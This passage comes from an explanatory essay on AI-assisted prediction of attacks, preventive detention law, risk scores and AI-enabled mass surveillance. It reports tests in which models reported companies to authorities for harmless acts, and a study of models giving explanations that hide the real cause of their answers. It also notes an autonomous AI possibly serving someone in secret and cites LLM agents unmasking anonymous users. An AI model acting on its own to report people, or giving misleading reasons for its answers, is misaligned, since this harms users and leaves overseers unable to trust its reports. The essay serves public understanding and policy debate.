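Later tests raised doubts about the models' judgement. In October 2025 Anthropic used Petri, a tool that automatically tests models in invented scenarios. Some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. They seemed to react to stories that sounded like scandals without checking whether anyone was being hurt. A model with the same weakness might report a user whose messages merely sound like a film killer's.

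Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the model should behave, says that an AI might in principle be right to report severe wrongdoing without permission. It tells Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

This caution makes sense at the scale of a popular chatbot. Suppose that 1.2 billion people each have one conversation a week with a model that wrongly reports one conversation in a million. The model would send the police 1,200 false reports a week, about six times as many as the referrals OpenAI made in three months. A model can avoid most of that harm by asking the user what they mean, or by flagging the conversation for a human reviewer to check before anyone calls the police.

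## When may someone be detained for what they have not yet done?

A flag from a camera, a tip line or a chatbot company is not evidence of a crime. Most flags for planned attacks would be wrong, and even a correct one may concern a plan that doesn't yet break any law. Police and courts can still act before an attack by taking away someone's guns, restricting their movements or imprisoning them. The proof they need depends on the measure.

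### Making preparation a crime

A government can make preparation itself an offence. In Britain, anyone who intends to commit an act of terrorism and does anything to prepare for it can go to prison for life. Prosecutors must prove both the intention and the conduct beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant can contest them before a jury. Conspiracy, an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, can also be an offence long before an attack. But it doesn't cover someone acting alone, and English law treats that person's acts as an attempt only once they go beyond preparation.

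British law defines terrorism as violence that serves a cause, such as a political or religious one, so planning a massacre out of a grudge is not terrorism. The teenager who murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024 had no fixed ideology. Hall (2025), a barrister who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, advised the government in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* to keep the definition and consider a new offence. He gave the example of police who raid a house and find careful handwritten plans for a massacre that the writer has shown to nobody. The writer could not be prosecuted, according to the BBC's *New law needed for Southport-type attacks, says terror watchdog*. The offence Hall proposed would cover any conduct in preparation for killing two or more people. In July 2026, the UK government promised to criminalise the planning of a mass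 casualty attack.

The gap in the law is narrower than the home secretary suggested in April 2026, when she told Parliament that planning an attack without an ideology was not a crime (Home Office, *The Southport Inquiry*, 2026). The laboratory technician would probably have broken the laws on chemical or biological weapons if he had started making his poison. But he might have committed no offence if he had only written down a plan and walked through the station.

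### Holding people before trial, or without one

In the United States, a federal judge can jail someone charged with a serious crime until trial because he is dangerous. The Supreme Court upheld this power in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Prosecutors said that Anthony Salerno was the boss of a Mafia family and relied largely on wiretaps, which his co-defendant dismissed as "tough talk". Under the law, prosecutors must show probable cause to believe that the defendant committed the crime charged, and clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would keep other people safe. The defendant can have a lawyer, testify, cross-examine witnesses and appeal quickly. The law limits how long he can wait for trial but allows for many delays, and the Court declined to say when detention would become too long.

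In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall imagined a jury acquitting a man whom the government had shown to be dangerous. The government would have to free him, although he would be as dangerous as before. Marshall concluded that the law jailed people for crimes they had not committed and used an unproven charge as the excuse. He also argued that the majority's reasoning would permit a night-time curfew for the unemployed if Congress found that they committed much of the violent crime. An AI trained on crime data could produce many correlations of that kind.

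Britain went further after September 11. A 2001 law let the home secretary detain a foreigner he could not deport, if he reasonably believed the person was a risk to national security and suspected the person of being a terrorist. The nine men in the House of Lords' *A & Ors v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), who were held in Belmarsh prison and elsewhere, had not been charged and had no prospect of a trial. They could appeal to a special commission, and they could leave the country, as two did, but otherwise the government could hold them indefinitely.

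*Judges' verdict on terror laws provokes constitutional crisis* (Dyer, White and Travis, 2004) reported that the judges ruled against the government by eight to one. Lord Nicholls called such imprisonment "anathema in any country which observes the rule of law" (JURIST, *Ruling on indefinite detention of foreign terror suspects*, 2004). But the judges ruled against it partly because it was discriminatory. The government did not detain British suspects who posed a similar threat, so it was hard to argue that it had to detain the foreigners. Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which restricted suspects of any nationality without imprisoning them.

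Since 2011 Britain has used terrorism prevention and investigation measures, or TPIMs, which can include an electronic tag, a curfew or a move to another town. Under the *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011*, a minister must reasonably believe that the person is or has been involved in terrorism-related activity, and reasonably consider the restrictions necessary. The minister must also ask the police whether they could realistically prosecute instead. Except in urgent cases, a court must give permission first, but it can do so without hearing the suspect and asks only whether the decision is "obviously flawed". A judge later reviews the order more fully and can cancel it. An order lasts a year, and the minister can extend it four times. Breaking its terms can lead to five to ten years in prison, according to the law firm Bindmans.

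Parliament has changed the standard of proof twice. In 2015 it replaced reasonable belief with the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. The UK government (2021) then proposed reasonable suspicion and said this would make only one of the five conditions easier to meet. Parallel Parliament's *Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Bill Debate* (2021) records that Lord Anderson, a former reviewer of terrorism laws, wanted to require the balance of probabilities after the first year. Parliament returned to reasonable belief. A forecast that someone has a 10% chance of attacking might justify a suspicion, but it would not meet the balance of probabilities. The test also concerns what the person has already done, while the forecast concerns what they may do.

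Some American states have red flag laws, which let judges order the removal of a dangerous person's guns. Florida passed one after the Parkland school shooting in 2018. Garen Wintemute and colleagues (2019) described 21 cases in California in which judges issued such orders over threatened mass shootings. None of the shootings took place, but without a comparison group nobody can say how many the orders prevented.

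| Measure | Standard of proof | Maximum length | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction for preparing terrorism (UK) | Beyond reasonable doubt | Life | Jury trial and appeal |
| Pre-trial detention (US federal courts) | Probable cause for the crime, clear and convincing evidence of danger | Until trial, with no fixed number of days | Hearing with a lawyer, quick appeal |
| Belmarsh detention (2001 law) | Minister's reasonable belief and suspicion | None | Special commission |
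| TPIM (UK) | Minister's reasonable belief | Five years, unless there is new terrorism-related activity | Court review |
| Gun removal (Florida) | Clear and convincing evidence | One year, renewable | Hearing within 14 days, one later request to end the order |

### Risk scores in bail and sentencing

American judges have used risk scores for years, so there is evidence on whether algorithms help them decide whom to jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied about 758,000 bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk New York's judges were supposed to consider.

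Comparing the model with the judges is hard because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But some judges are stricter than others, and cases reach them more or less at random. The researchers therefore used the model to choose which of the defendants released by lenient judges to jail, until it was as strict as the stricter judges, and compared the results with those of the stricter judges.

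In the simulation, using the model's predictions to decide whom to jail could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

Results in real courtrooms have been much less impressive. Megan Stevenson (2018) found that when Kentucky made judges consider risk scores, slightly more defendants were released, both missed court dates and crimes rose, and the judges gradually returned to their old habits. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided in nearly 1,900 cases whether the judge would see a risk score. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that following the score alone would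 generally have led to worse ones. The score came from a simple points system, so the trial provides little evidence about what a better model could do.

In another American city, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled its risk scores. But judges may overrule a score because they care about something other than risk. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia's judges were lenient to young offenders, probably because they thought them less to blame, even though young offenders are more likely to reoffend.

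Predicting which defendants will miss court is also much easier than predicting who will commit terrorism. About 15% of the defendants released in New York missed a court date, so the model had tens of thousands of examples to learn from, and all the defendants had already been arrested.

### A 10% chance of killing a thousand people

Suppose an AI correctly estimates that a man who has committed no crime has a 10% chance of killing a thousand people in the next year. If he is left free, the expected number of deaths is 100. If he instead had a 10% chance of killing one person, it would be 0.1.

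The law professor Christopher Slobogin argues that the more severely the state wants to restrict someone, the more danger it should have to prove. One way to measure the danger is to multiply the chance of an attack by the harm it would cause. Defenders of preventive detention point to quarantine, which confines people because they might infect others, even though they have done nothing wrong.

In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that the state has a duty to prevent harm, but insist that it must treat people as responsible agents who can still decide not to commit a crime. On this view, detaining someone because of a forecast denies them the chance to make the right choice, because a person, unlike a virus, can change their mind.

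The simplest way to compare the two cases is to count the years people lose. Suppose each victim loses 40 years of life, a year in prison is as bad as losing a year of life, and a year's detention prevents the attack altogether. The table shows what happens on average if the state detains one such person for a year.

| Chance of attack | Victims | Years of life saved | Years in prison for someone who would not have attacked |
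|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 1 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 400 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.99 |

At a 10% chance of killing, the calculation supports detention even if there would be only one victim. Many people who would detain the mass killer would find that hard to accept. The calculation supports detention whenever the chance of killing one person is above 1 in 41, or the chance of killing a thousand is above about 1 in 40,000. The tool in the imaginary country flagged about 300,000 people, of whom roughly one in a thousand was a plotter. If each plotter would otherwise kill a thousand people, this reasoning would justify imprisoning all 300,000.

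These calculations leave out some important effects. Calls from relatives to the police have exposed many real plots, but relatives might stop calling if a call could put an innocent brother in prison. A year in prison may also only postpone an attack. If the forecast is still 10% on the day of his release, the same reasoning would support holding him for another year, and for each year after that if the forecast doesn't fall.

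England has tried something similar with convicted offenders. From 2005, courts could give people they judged dangerous an indefinite sentence, which lasted until a parole board was satisfied they were safe to release. It is very hard for a prisoner to prove that he would behave well outside. Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but not for those already serving it. In *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes*, the UK government promises to end what it calls an injustice, after some prisoners have spent nearly 20 years inside.

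Even so, doing nothing about a real 10% chance of a thousand deaths would be hard to defend. Whether detention is justified depends largely on what else the state could do.

### Visits, treatment and castor beans

The case for detention should count only the risk that would remain after milder measures. On the figures in the table, if a police visit and psychiatric treatment reduced the man's chance of attacking from 10% to 1%, detaining him would no longer be worth it to prevent an attack with one victim, though it would be for an attack with a thousand. But killing a thousand people usually takes something scarce, such as a pathogen or a large amount of explosive, so denying him materials should work much better against that kind of attack than against one with a kitchen knife.

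The Southport killer's history shows that authorities can have many chances to act without detaining someone for a predicted crime. According to the Home Office, police answered five calls to his home and once found him in public with a knife. He was also referred three times to Prevent, Britain's programme for diverting people from terrorism. Officers considered each referral separately and, because he had no fixed ideology, didn't refer him to Channel, a panel that could have assessed and managed the risk. The inquiry concluded that this was contrary to the guidance at the time.

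He had also bought castor beans online to make the poison ricin, and a court later convicted him under the Biological Weapons Act. If he had already started this when the police were dealing with him, a search might have given them grounds to arrest him for a crime he had already committed. The government now wants to stop shops selling castor beans to people without a licence, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. This restriction would inconvenience some gardeners and would not have stopped him from getting a knife.

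Milder measures need someone to carry them out. The Home Office said that no agency had taken charge of the Southport case and that there was still no clear approach to violent people who aren't drawn to terrorism. In October, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance* (Merrick, 2026) reported that councils wanted guidance so that they would not have to decide whether a violence-prone person was a potential terrorist. An AI could have linked the three referrals, but the case would still have needed a social worker.

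### Contesting an AI's inference

Someone accused of buying castor beans can produce a receipt showing that he bought something else. An AI's assessment that he is dangerous is harder to rebut. He can check whether the records about him are correct and ask how often the system is wrong about people like him, but he needs access to the system to challenge its reasoning.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered this in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company kept its method secret, so Loomis couldn't find out how the program weighed his answers and criminal record.

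The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the information that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison, and that judges must receive written warnings about its limits. Checking the inputs protects against mistaken identity, but it would not reveal that the program had given too much weight to a correct fact, such as Loomis's age.

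One of the warnings concerned race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk, but 23% of the white ones. COMPAS's maker answered that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 of 100 in another, and that a tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend in each group. If 60% of its flags are right in both groups, it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people who will not reoffend in the first group (40%) and 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). A defendant can fairly object to that difference even if the company's figures are correct.

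A language model can give reasons in plain English, which COMPAS could not, but those may not be the reasons it reached its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, and explained their choices without mentioning the pattern. Newer models may explain their answers more accurately, but a defendant needs a way to check. His expert could change one fact, for example by removing the ventilation question, and run the same model again to see whether the verdict changes. The authorities would have to keep the exact model and records they used, and let the defence use them.

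A suspect's rights are weakest in the hearings where forecasts matter most. The ordinary rules of evidence don't apply when an American federal judge decides whether to detain someone before trial. In British cases involving terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs), the government can rely on secret evidence, which a security-cleared lawyer may see but generally can't discuss with the suspect afterwards. The House of Lords ruled in 2009 that people under control orders, which TPIMs later replaced, must know enough about the allegations to give their lawyers effective instructions. If the allegation is only that a model found a pattern in a thousand records, a one-line summary of the model's conclusion would give the suspect nothing to answer.

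A superintelligence could make this worse by being right for reasons that no judge or defence expert could follow. If it led the police to ricin in a cupboard, they could test the substance, and the defendant could dispute that it was his. If it produced only a forecast, he could not prove that he would not have attacked, even if he showed that every record it used was accurate and innocent.

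## How does a tool for finding attackers become mass surveillance?

Rules on detention limit what a state may do to people it suspects, but they do much less to limit whom it looks for. Software that can find people secretly planning an attack can also find others with reasons to hide.

### Changing the query

Software would find the laboratory technician by connecting his purchases, messages and movements. A journalist's source in a government ministry leaves similar traces, such as a second phone and a meeting far from the office. So do the organisers of a banned protest, who buy supplies, visit the site in advance and move their conversations to an encrypted app. An analyst could look for any of them in the same records. Engineers would have to retrain an older classifier for each new target, but a language model needs only a new instruction.

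Moscow's metro introduced a facial recognition system, Sfera, as a modern way to pay fares. By 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a comparison of six government and police systems. Many past protesters said police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun.

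Political opponents are also easier to find than terrorists, because there are more of them. The tool in the imaginary country of 300 million people flagged 99% of plotters and 0.1% of everyone else, and only one flag in a thousand was correct. If 1% of the population supports a banned party, and the tool recognises them equally well, it will flag 2.97 million supporters and 297,000 other people, so ten flags in eleven will be correct. A tool that is nearly useless against terrorism could therefore work well against an opposition movement, and a government that wants to frighten people may not mind the mistakes.

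### The cost of reading everything

Governments used to need many people to watch a population. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million, or one employee for every 180 East Germans and one informant for every 87. At the same ratios, the imaginary country would need about 1.7 million staff and 3.4 million informants.

Even the Stasi could read only a fraction of what people wrote and said. One person's messages and some of their conversations might come to 10,000 words a day, which would take 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Reading that much for each of 300 million people would take 25 million readers working eight hours a day, every day.

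A language model could do it far more cheaply. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and 10,000 English words a day come to about 13,300 tokens, or 4.9 million per person per year. In November 2025, Google charged $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the leading models. At that price, the reading would cost about $10 per person per year, or $2.9 billion for the whole country. OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model cost $0.05 per million, which would reduce the bill to about 24 cents a person. A government could have a cheap model read everything and use a better one only for text that looked interesting.

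This estimate covers only the reading. The government would also have to obtain the messages, record and transcribe speech, store the results and pay people to follow up the flags. Encryption could make the messages much harder to obtain. The estimate also assumes that the model considers each day separately. If it reread the previous 29 days every time to notice a plan developing, the cost would rise to about $290 a person. Keeping a short summary of each day would avoid most of the added cost, but the summary might leave out details that mattered later.

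### What made people suspicious in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in western China, is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Police there use a phone app to communicate with a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained a copy of the app and had a security company reverse-engineer it.

The authorities describe the platform as a defence against terrorism. But Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* found that it appears to collect data on everyone in the region and that most of what it treats as suspicious has no clear connection to terrorism. The platform flags people for using more electricity than normal or a phone that isn't registered to them. The app prompts officers to investigate the relatives of people who have obtained a new phone number. It also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and treats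 avoiding the front door as a warning sign.

A flag could lead to interrogation without a lawyer and indefinite detention in a "political education" camp. The Chinese government claimed in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps held up to a million people, or up to about 77 for each claimed arrest.

The software seems to have been fairly crude. Much of it followed simple rules, such as sending an officer to investigate if a car's driver was not its registered owner. People did most of the work. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents, and one official lamented that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. Human Rights Watch doubted that they could sustain so much labour. It examined a 2017 version of the app but could not see inside the central system,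 which may have been more sophisticated. Still, Xinjiang shows that a state can repress millions of people without advanced AI. Today's language models could take over much of the form-filling and reading that exhausted those officials.

### Protest, weather and facial recognition

Governments buy more surveillance technology where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to tell whether the technology reduces protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used the weather to get around this problem. According to ScienceBlog, the paper combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China with nearly three million government contracts.

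They first found that when unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) was one standard deviation higher, local police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, which suggests that the police were responding to the unrest.

Next they tested whether the technology worked. Some weather makes protest more likely, and the police can't control it. Leaving out the control variables, the model is

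unrest = *β*₁ × AI + *β*₂ × weather + *β*₃ × (weather × AI).

Here "AI" is the facial recognition that the police had bought by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather, both in standard deviations from the average. The estimates of *β*₂ and *β*₃ were 0.92 and −0.23. Protest-friendly weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average amount of facial recognition, and by 0.69, a quarter less, where the police had one standard deviation more of the technology. When Beraja and colleagues measured purchases of facial recognition and cameras together, the reduction was more than half.

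Facial recognition and other AI bought by departments outside the police had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run prefectures buying more software. But the purchases were not random, and the police may have discouraged protest in the same places by other means. The estimate for facial recognition alone is also imprecise, and in the simplest analysis it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

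Police forces that bought facial recognition also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. The companies that won contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in one country can therefore help pay for products that other governments buy.

### Finding critics who don't give their names

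OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user used ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. One report claimed that 300 people worked on these operations in a single province. The reports also described using AI to monitor and profile targets, mostly with locally run open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

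OpenAI banned the account, but the ban doesn't affect models that run elsewhere. ChatGPT had refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's future prime minister, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI found online activity that matched several of the user's claims, but it could not verify the claims about staff numbers or the use of local models. The results were often weak. By the user's own account, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments. More alarmingly, the user also claimed that a young woman in China was arrested on suspicion of writing a pro-Taiwan tweet.

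To punish an anonymous critic, a government must first find out who the critic is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times, so about 90% of its answers were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, whereas a human investigator might need hours.

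These users were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their real names have little reason to hide other clues. The agent apparently identified nine of 33 scientists in a harder test, using interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing, although Lermen and colleagues had to judge the matches themselves. A careful dissident might still avoid being identified, but at these prices a government could try to identify 100,000 anonymous accounts for less than $400,000, and many of its critics will have mentioned their job, town or old school at some point. Even if the agent were as accurate as it was on Hacker News, about one name in ten would be wrong, so the government would punish some people for another person's opinions.

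### From stolen cars to an abortion

Function creep happens in democracies too. The American company Flock Safety sells police forces, businesses and neighbourhood associations cameras that read number plates, mainly to solve crimes such as car theft. Sania and colleagues report that the cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities. Police forces can let each other search their camera records, so an officer investigating a stolen car can track the car across state lines.

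In May 2025 an officer in Johnson County, Texas, used this network to look for a woman. The reason in the search log, which 404 Media published, was "had an abortion, search for female". The search covered more than 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later published documents showing that deputies had opened a "death investigation" and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The prosecutors told them they could not.

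A town that bought cameras to catch car thieves became part of a nationwide search for a woman who had ended a pregnancy, without anyone installing a new camera or changing the software. The network came to be used for immigration enforcement in a similar way. Local officers ran searches on behalf of federal agents, and this informal sharing gave federal agencies a way around state laws that restrict the use of license plate data.

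Flock requires officers to enter a reason for each search. Sania and colleagues found this to be a weak safeguard, because many officers enter vague reasons and Flock can't tell when a user is abusing the system. The Texas search became public because the officer's reason was unusually specific. If he had typed "investigation", an auditor would probably have found nothing odd.

### Data that agencies can buy

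In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies can often avoid this requirement by buying similar data from a broker.

The location data usually comes from ordinary phone apps. A weather app may contain another company's code that records the phone's location. When an app shows an advert, it may also send the phone's advertising ID and location to dozens of companies that bid for the space, and some of them keep the information even if they lose the auction. Brokers combine these records and sell access to them. A customer can draw a line around a building on a map, see which phones were inside, and then track one of them to where it is kept overnight.

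The records don't normally include names, but a home address and a workplace are often enough to work out a person's name. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

US agencies argue that constitutional limits on searches don't apply to something anyone can buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for commercial data. A 1986 law restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it generally doesn't cover a broker who got the data from an app. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that a broker whose sources included a Muslim prayer app had sold location data to US military contractors. Advisers to the director of national intelligence concluded in 2022 that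 commercial data included sensitive information on nearly everyone, the kind agencies could once collect only by targeting particular people.

Advertisers and foreign governments buy the same data, so defenders of these purchases can argue that it would be strange to deny it only to the people protecting the country. That is a fair objection to a ban that covers only the police, but it is also a reason to restrict sales to all buyers. AI lets agencies analyse far more of the data they buy. Anthropic has refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance.

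### What people stop reading and saying

People may change their behaviour even if nobody ever looks at their records. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) tested this by comparing views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after Edward Snowden's surveillance revelations of June 2013. Views fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and went from trending upward to trending downward. Other popular articles did not show the same change.

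Part of the fall may have been interest in terrorism returning to normal after the Boston Marathon bombing, which took place two months before the revelations. But Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern across 11 countries, where people did fewer Google searches for terms that might get them into trouble with the US government. In an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016), some participants who had been reminded of government monitoring became less willing to express opinions they thought were unpopular. The effect is probably real, since studies using different methods had similar results, but there is little evidence in them of how large it is today or how long it lasts.

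The effect is likely to be much stronger where the punishment is severe and the rules are unclear. One former Xinjiang resident told Human Rights Watch that people didn't know whether the apps and web pages on their phones counted as "unlawful" or "terrorist". Many others said they avoided saying anything of substance. This uncertainty lets a government suppress far more activity than it could check.

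### Officials who refuse orders

A surveillance state has traditionally depended on thousands of people following orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces who had gathered to stop them held back. A month later Harald Jäger, a Stasi officer at a Berlin border crossing, faced a growing crowd and opened the gate without orders.

AI could make such refusals rarer, because a government that needs fewer officials has fewer people to persuade. The government can also use AI to monitor the officials it keeps. The Xinjiang app scored officials there on how well they completed their tasks, and the authorities detained some they considered disloyal. Fewer people could also reveal what the system was doing, as Snowden did. Software can't yet make most arrests, so officers can still refuse to make them, but they may see only a name and a risk score.

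Human discretion can protect people from a bad government, but officials don't always refuse for good reasons. In the American South, many sheriffs declined to protect Black citizens from violence, which shielded the attackers from the law. A system that applied the law equally might have served those citizens better.

### Laws that were worth breaking

Perfect enforcement would also have prevented some of the law-breaking that led to moral progress. In the United States, people who helped slaves escape broke the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. In England, sex between men was a crime until 1967. If the police had caught every man who broke that law, few gay couples could have lived together, and their friends and relatives would have had less chance to see that the law was wrong. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike made this argument in 2013 about same-sex marriage and cannabis in the United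 States.

Martin Luther King broke segregation laws openly and accepted the penalty, so surveillance would not necessarily have stopped him. But the FBI tapped his phones because it suspected that one of his advisers had communist ties, and then used what it learned from its surveillance to try to destroy his reputation. It also sent him an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. The attorney general had approved the phone taps, so official permission did not prevent the abuse.

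Moral reform has sometimes depended on people breaking the law, which is a strong argument against enforcing every law perfectly. But most crime does nothing for moral reform, and members of the Ku Klux Klan also thought they were breaking the law for a cause. The argument is also weak against a system that stops only mass killing, since no movement for justice has needed to release a pathogen. A lot therefore depends on whether such a system would stay limited to that purpose.

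### Freedom from crime

Crime takes away freedom as well. A murder victim loses all of their liberties, and someone who can't walk home safely or open a shop without paying a gang has lost liberties that most people care about every day.

El Salvador's crackdown on gangs is hard to judge by the state's abuses alone. The country's murder rate fell from more than 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to about 2 in 2024. Much of that fall came before President Nayib Bukele declared a state of emergency in 2022, but the police then jailed more than 80,000 alleged gang members, and the gangs lost control of whole neighbourhoods. The government has since released about 8,000 of the detainees. Bukele won re-election in 2024 with about 85% of the vote.

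Better detection could in principle provide some of this safety with far fewer wrongful arrests. Chatham House's argument that accurate prediction could reduce intrusive monitoring applies to ordinary policing too. New York police stopped people in the street about 686,000 times in 2011, and nearly nine in ten stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons. A tool that reliably recognised who was carrying an illegal gun could have spared innocent people hundreds of thousands of stops. But the tool would have to scan everyone who walked past, and police could later search the scan results for another purpose unless the tool deleted them. New York also reduced its stops without such a tool, to fewer than 25,000 by 2015, after lawsuits and political pressure, and crime did not surge.

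El Salvador's bargain also looks worse once the government has less to fear from critics. In 2025 police arrested Ruth López, a lawyer who had investigated official corruption, and Bukele's allies in the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

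## Who would control the system, and could the AI itself be trusted?

El Salvador's government used its police against gang members and then against a lawyer who had investigated official corruption. Any detection system could be misused in the same way, so it matters who decides whom it looks for and who can stop them. A national government is the most likely operator, but AI companies already do part of the work. An international body could run some of the system, and a very capable AI might one day run most of it with little supervision.

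| Controller | Who sets the threshold for action | Who can inspect the system | Who can switch it off | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | Ministers and agency heads, within the law | Judges, legislators and watchdogs with security clearance | The government, or a legislature that withdraws its powers or money | Leaders turn it on their opponents |
| AI company | Executives | The company's staff, and courts if someone sues | The company, as long as it runs the model itself | It puts its business first or gives in to a government |
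| International body | Member states, by negotiation | Inspectors whom the members accept | The members together, or one member on its own territory | Deadlock, or members hunting their own critics |
| AI with wide autonomy | The AI, following goals its developers tried to give it | Experts with access to its internals, if they can understand them | Whoever controls its computers, if they can manage without it | It pursues the wrong goal or secretly serves someone |

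In practice, several of these usually share control. The American government and Anthropic have spent most of 2026 fighting over how to divide it.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. It could use the model for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

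In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

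Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. A few days later, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

### The Pentagon's argument

Officials who decide how to use force and surveillance answer to elected leaders, while company executives answer to shareholders. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". If the law permits too much surveillance, Congress can tighten it for every agency and supplier. When one company sets a stricter limit, a few executives are making national policy, and their successors could reverse it without a vote.

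Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, develops this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks it can't expect to become embedded in military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The institute argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical tool creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

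The Pentagon also had practical worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, says its leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. An officer facing a swarm of drones might not have time to call. Nobody can inspect a language model as thoroughly as a piece of hardware, so a customer that no longer trusts the supplier can't be certain that the next version contains nothing harmful. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge at a May hearing called Claude a "fundamental black box".

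### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic replies that "lawful" is a weak limit on surveillance, because legislators wrote the law before AI could combine scattered records into a profile of anyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. His main objection on weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customers about where its product fails, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on Anthropic having better morals than the government.

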